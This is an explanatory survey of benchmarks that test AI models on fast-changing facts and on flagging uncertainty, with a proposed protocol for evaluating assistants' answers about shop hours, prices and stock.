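A more accurate model isn't always better at flagging uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models abstained when they should have. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B had an average accuracy of 81% and abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it. A version of Llama 3.1 70B was slightly less accurate, at 79%, but abstained on 67%. These models are old, but a developer who chose between them on accuracy would have picked the one that more often answered when it should have abstained.

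### RealTime QA and FreshQA

An ordinary test has fixed questions and answers, so it is poorly suited to facts that change. For *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) posted about 30 new multiple-choice questions each Saturday from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and accepted answers until the next set appeared.

In the first year, GPT-3 got 66.5% right with Google search results and 44.9% without them. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" lowered its score with search to 58.4%, an early sign that models had trouble recognizing when no answer fitted. GPT-3's score held up if the search was done within about 24 hours of posting, but dropped substantially after that. AIMS's *RealTime QA*, an entry in a Stanford catalog of AI tests, now lists the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models' scores are too close to the top to tell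 the models apart.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, kept the questions and updated the answers. Their test, FreshQA, has 600 questions in four classes.

| Class | How soon the answer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | Which breed of dog was Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
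| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film? |
| False-premise | The question assumes something untrue | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (He didn't play.) |

These classes are coarser than the twelve that Piryani and colleagues use, and they put a shop's hours and its prices only one class apart. FreshQA also leaves out answers that are likely to change more than once a week, which excludes most questions about what a shop has in stock. *CRAG* (2024) added a class for answers that change within seconds, such as a share price, and defined the right answer as the one that was correct at the time of the search.

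FreshQA's relaxed grading requires only that the main answer be right, while its strict grading also requires every other statement in the reply to be accurate and current. The difference between the two scores is the share of replies that give the right main answer but include false or outdated details.

Both grading modes give credit only for a confident, definite answer or one the reader can obviously infer. Under strict grading, a reply that warns about its 2021 knowledge cutoff gets credit only if the fact clearly hasn't changed since then. The warning is therefore accepted only when the user doesn't need it, and an outdated answer gets no credit even with a fair warning. In the original test, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT declined 16%, but GPT-4 got no credit for declining.

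Keeping FreshQA current takes regular work. In October 2024 the project's page, FreshLLMs, promised updates every week or on request.

### Tests that update themselves

Newer tests automate most of this work. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) uses a language model to write questions from recent news articles, with a new set planned every quarter. Each release costs about $700 to build. Systems correctly answered between 11% and 90% of the 200 questions in the current set that a person had checked.

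The search system had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's own search and 74% with the researchers' search program, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% with Anthropic's search and 82% with the researchers' program. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers limited the number of searches only in their own program, but the scores clearly depend on both the model and the search system.

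Test questions can also come from databases. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata from different dates and asks about the facts that were added or changed in between. Two small models, tested with and without search methods, averaged 28.8% on changes from late 2021 and 12.2% on changes from mid-2025. The older facts were probably in the models' training data. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a similar system, where adding a new president to a database automatically updates the questions and answers.

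*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 320 Chinese-language questions with a short program instead of a stored answer. The program visits a website and extracts the answer while the model is working on the question. One program checks whether a Beijing arts center has any performances the next day. The best of eight models, Doubao-Seed-1.8, scored an average of 46.5% over six days in January 2026. About 20% of the failures occurred because a model relied on search snippets without opening the page. Website changes broke about 5% of the programs, but an AI agent repaired them all.

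The daily runs also show how much a single day's result can mislead. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.1% on the first day and 41.6% on the second. On a later day, Zhou and colleagues added an instruction to put the current date ahead of dates found in search results. They credit it with raising the score on questions of medium difficulty to 40.4%, but that score had been 40.2% five days earlier without it.

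### How these tests go wrong

Models can answer some test questions from memory. When Zhang and colleagues turned off internet access, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 74.3% of FreshQA correctly, and 46.8% of its fast-changing questions, compared with 20.5% of the news questions in LiveNewsBench. FreshQA's questions stay the same and many of its answers change slowly, so later models can learn them in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans to remove questions that most leading models can answer without the web, but only once a year, because fresh material is scarce and new questions are expensive.

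Answers can also leak through search. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents medical exam questions that many websites reproduce. On 60 of 100 sampled questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. The increase is small, but enough to change the order of two closely matched systems.

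Expired reference answers are a more serious problem for time-sensitive facts. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. These old references caused GPT-4o-mini's correct, current answers to be marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the questions. The true figures may differ somewhat, because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic search that was right only about 90% of the time.

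Even tests of recent knowledge can have outdated reference answers. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined the fast-changing questions from FreshQA and two other tests. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without. When they examined the leading models' failures, they found that some of the reference answers were at fault. In 86% of those cases, either the answer had changed or the cited page no longer supported it.

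Most of these tests use a language model to compare each reply with the reference answer, and that grader can be out of date too. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that such graders often don't follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, so a grader trained on the previous prime minister's name may mark the right name wrong. But when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade one model's replies to 109 questions three times, it agreed with human graders on 326 of the 327 judgments. A grader is also likely to have weaker knowledge of a small pharmacy's hours than of a prime minister. Still, ordinary software can compare two closing times without relying on any such knowledge.

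Test questions usually make clear what the assistant should look up, but users' requests often don't. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a museum in Normandy that is closed until October 2027. When asked whether the museum would be open, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it was closed. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, the same model recommended the museum as an afternoon stop without checking.

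Their test applies this comparison to people who have recently died or left office. One question asks directly whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. Its indirect partner asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword. The researchers keep an indirect question only if the model names the person every time with search turned off, so that leaving out the name reflects a successful check.

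When asked about deaths, models with their own search tools did a median of 40.5 percentage points worse on the indirect questions at low reasoning effort and 27.5 points worse at high effort. For people who had left office, the drops were 18.7 and 15.0 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change. In a version that recorded every search, most failures on deaths occurred because the model never checked. An assistant planning errands could easily make the same mistake about a pharmacy's hours.

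### A protocol for hours, prices and stock

No existing test measures how well assistants flag doubtful answers about shops, but most of the methods for building one exist. A good test would start with a sample of places that includes small towns and villages. Existing tests lean toward cities. Chen and Koudas used 19, and LocalSearchBench covers nine. A register of licensed businesses is a better source than search results, which leave out shops with little presence online. The sample should include some places that share a name with a place elsewhere. The test should also include a few questions about each shop with stable answers, such as which street it is on, to detect needless flags.

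The tester then has to find the true answer at the same time as the assistant gives its own. This is the biggest gap in existing work. Empirank and Insites compared claims about businesses with online evidence, which may be as old as the assistant's source. Calling the shop is better, and one call can check the answers of every assistant in the test. The caller should ask "What time do you close today?" rather than "Do you close at 6?", because a busy employee may just say yes. For prices, a visit is safer because the tester can record the exact product, the branch and any member discount.

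The faster a fact changes, the closer together the question and the check must be. If opening hours stay the same for two years on average, a call on the same day is soon enough. If an item's stock status lasts 12 hours on average, it has an 8% chance of changing within an hour and a 2% chance within 15 minutes. Zhou and colleagues have solved this timing problem for websites, and their method would suit shops with a reliable stock page.

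For every reply, the tester should record the model, its search tool, the date and time in its instructions, and every location signal it received. A missing date may explain some of the outdated answers in the voting audit by de la Fuente and colleagues. Chen and Koudas varied the declared city and the network separately. A test about shops could do the same and add a condition with no location. In that condition, the right reply to "When does the pharmacy on Mill Street close?" is to ask which town.

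Evaluators should ask the assistant each question several times on the same day, and again on other days after rechecking the correct answer. Repeats show how consistent an assistant is, but they don't replace a large sample of places, because five replies about one pharmacy may all come from the same old listing. In the worked example, the assistant flagged 36 of 40 wrong answers, which suggests a true rate between about 77% and 96%. Narrowing that range to about three points either way would take 400 wrong answers, or 1,000 time-sensitive questions if 40% of the answers are wrong.

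The tester needs to compare wordings separately, for example by asking about the same shop with "now" or "today", without those words, and as part of a request to plan an afternoon's errands. Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared questions with and without such cues, but did not use the same question in both forms. Phukan and colleagues paired a direct and an indirect question about the same change, though not about shops.

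The last step is to score the wording of each reply as well as its answer. Ahmed and colleagues automatically graded answers as timely, superseded or unclear, which separates outdated answers from other failures. A second label should record whether the reply has no flag, a general disclaimer or a specific warning. De la Fuente and colleagues had no separate label for hedged replies. Replies that give no answer should be counted separately, because otherwise an assistant could avoid every confident error by declining every question.

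People labeling the flags shouldn't know which answers were right, because someone who knows the shop closed at 5:30 may read "it usually closes at 6" as a fair warning. They should also check the details of each warning. A reply that dates its information to February gets credit for the date only if the source supports it, and a phone number helps only if someone at the right pharmacy answers.
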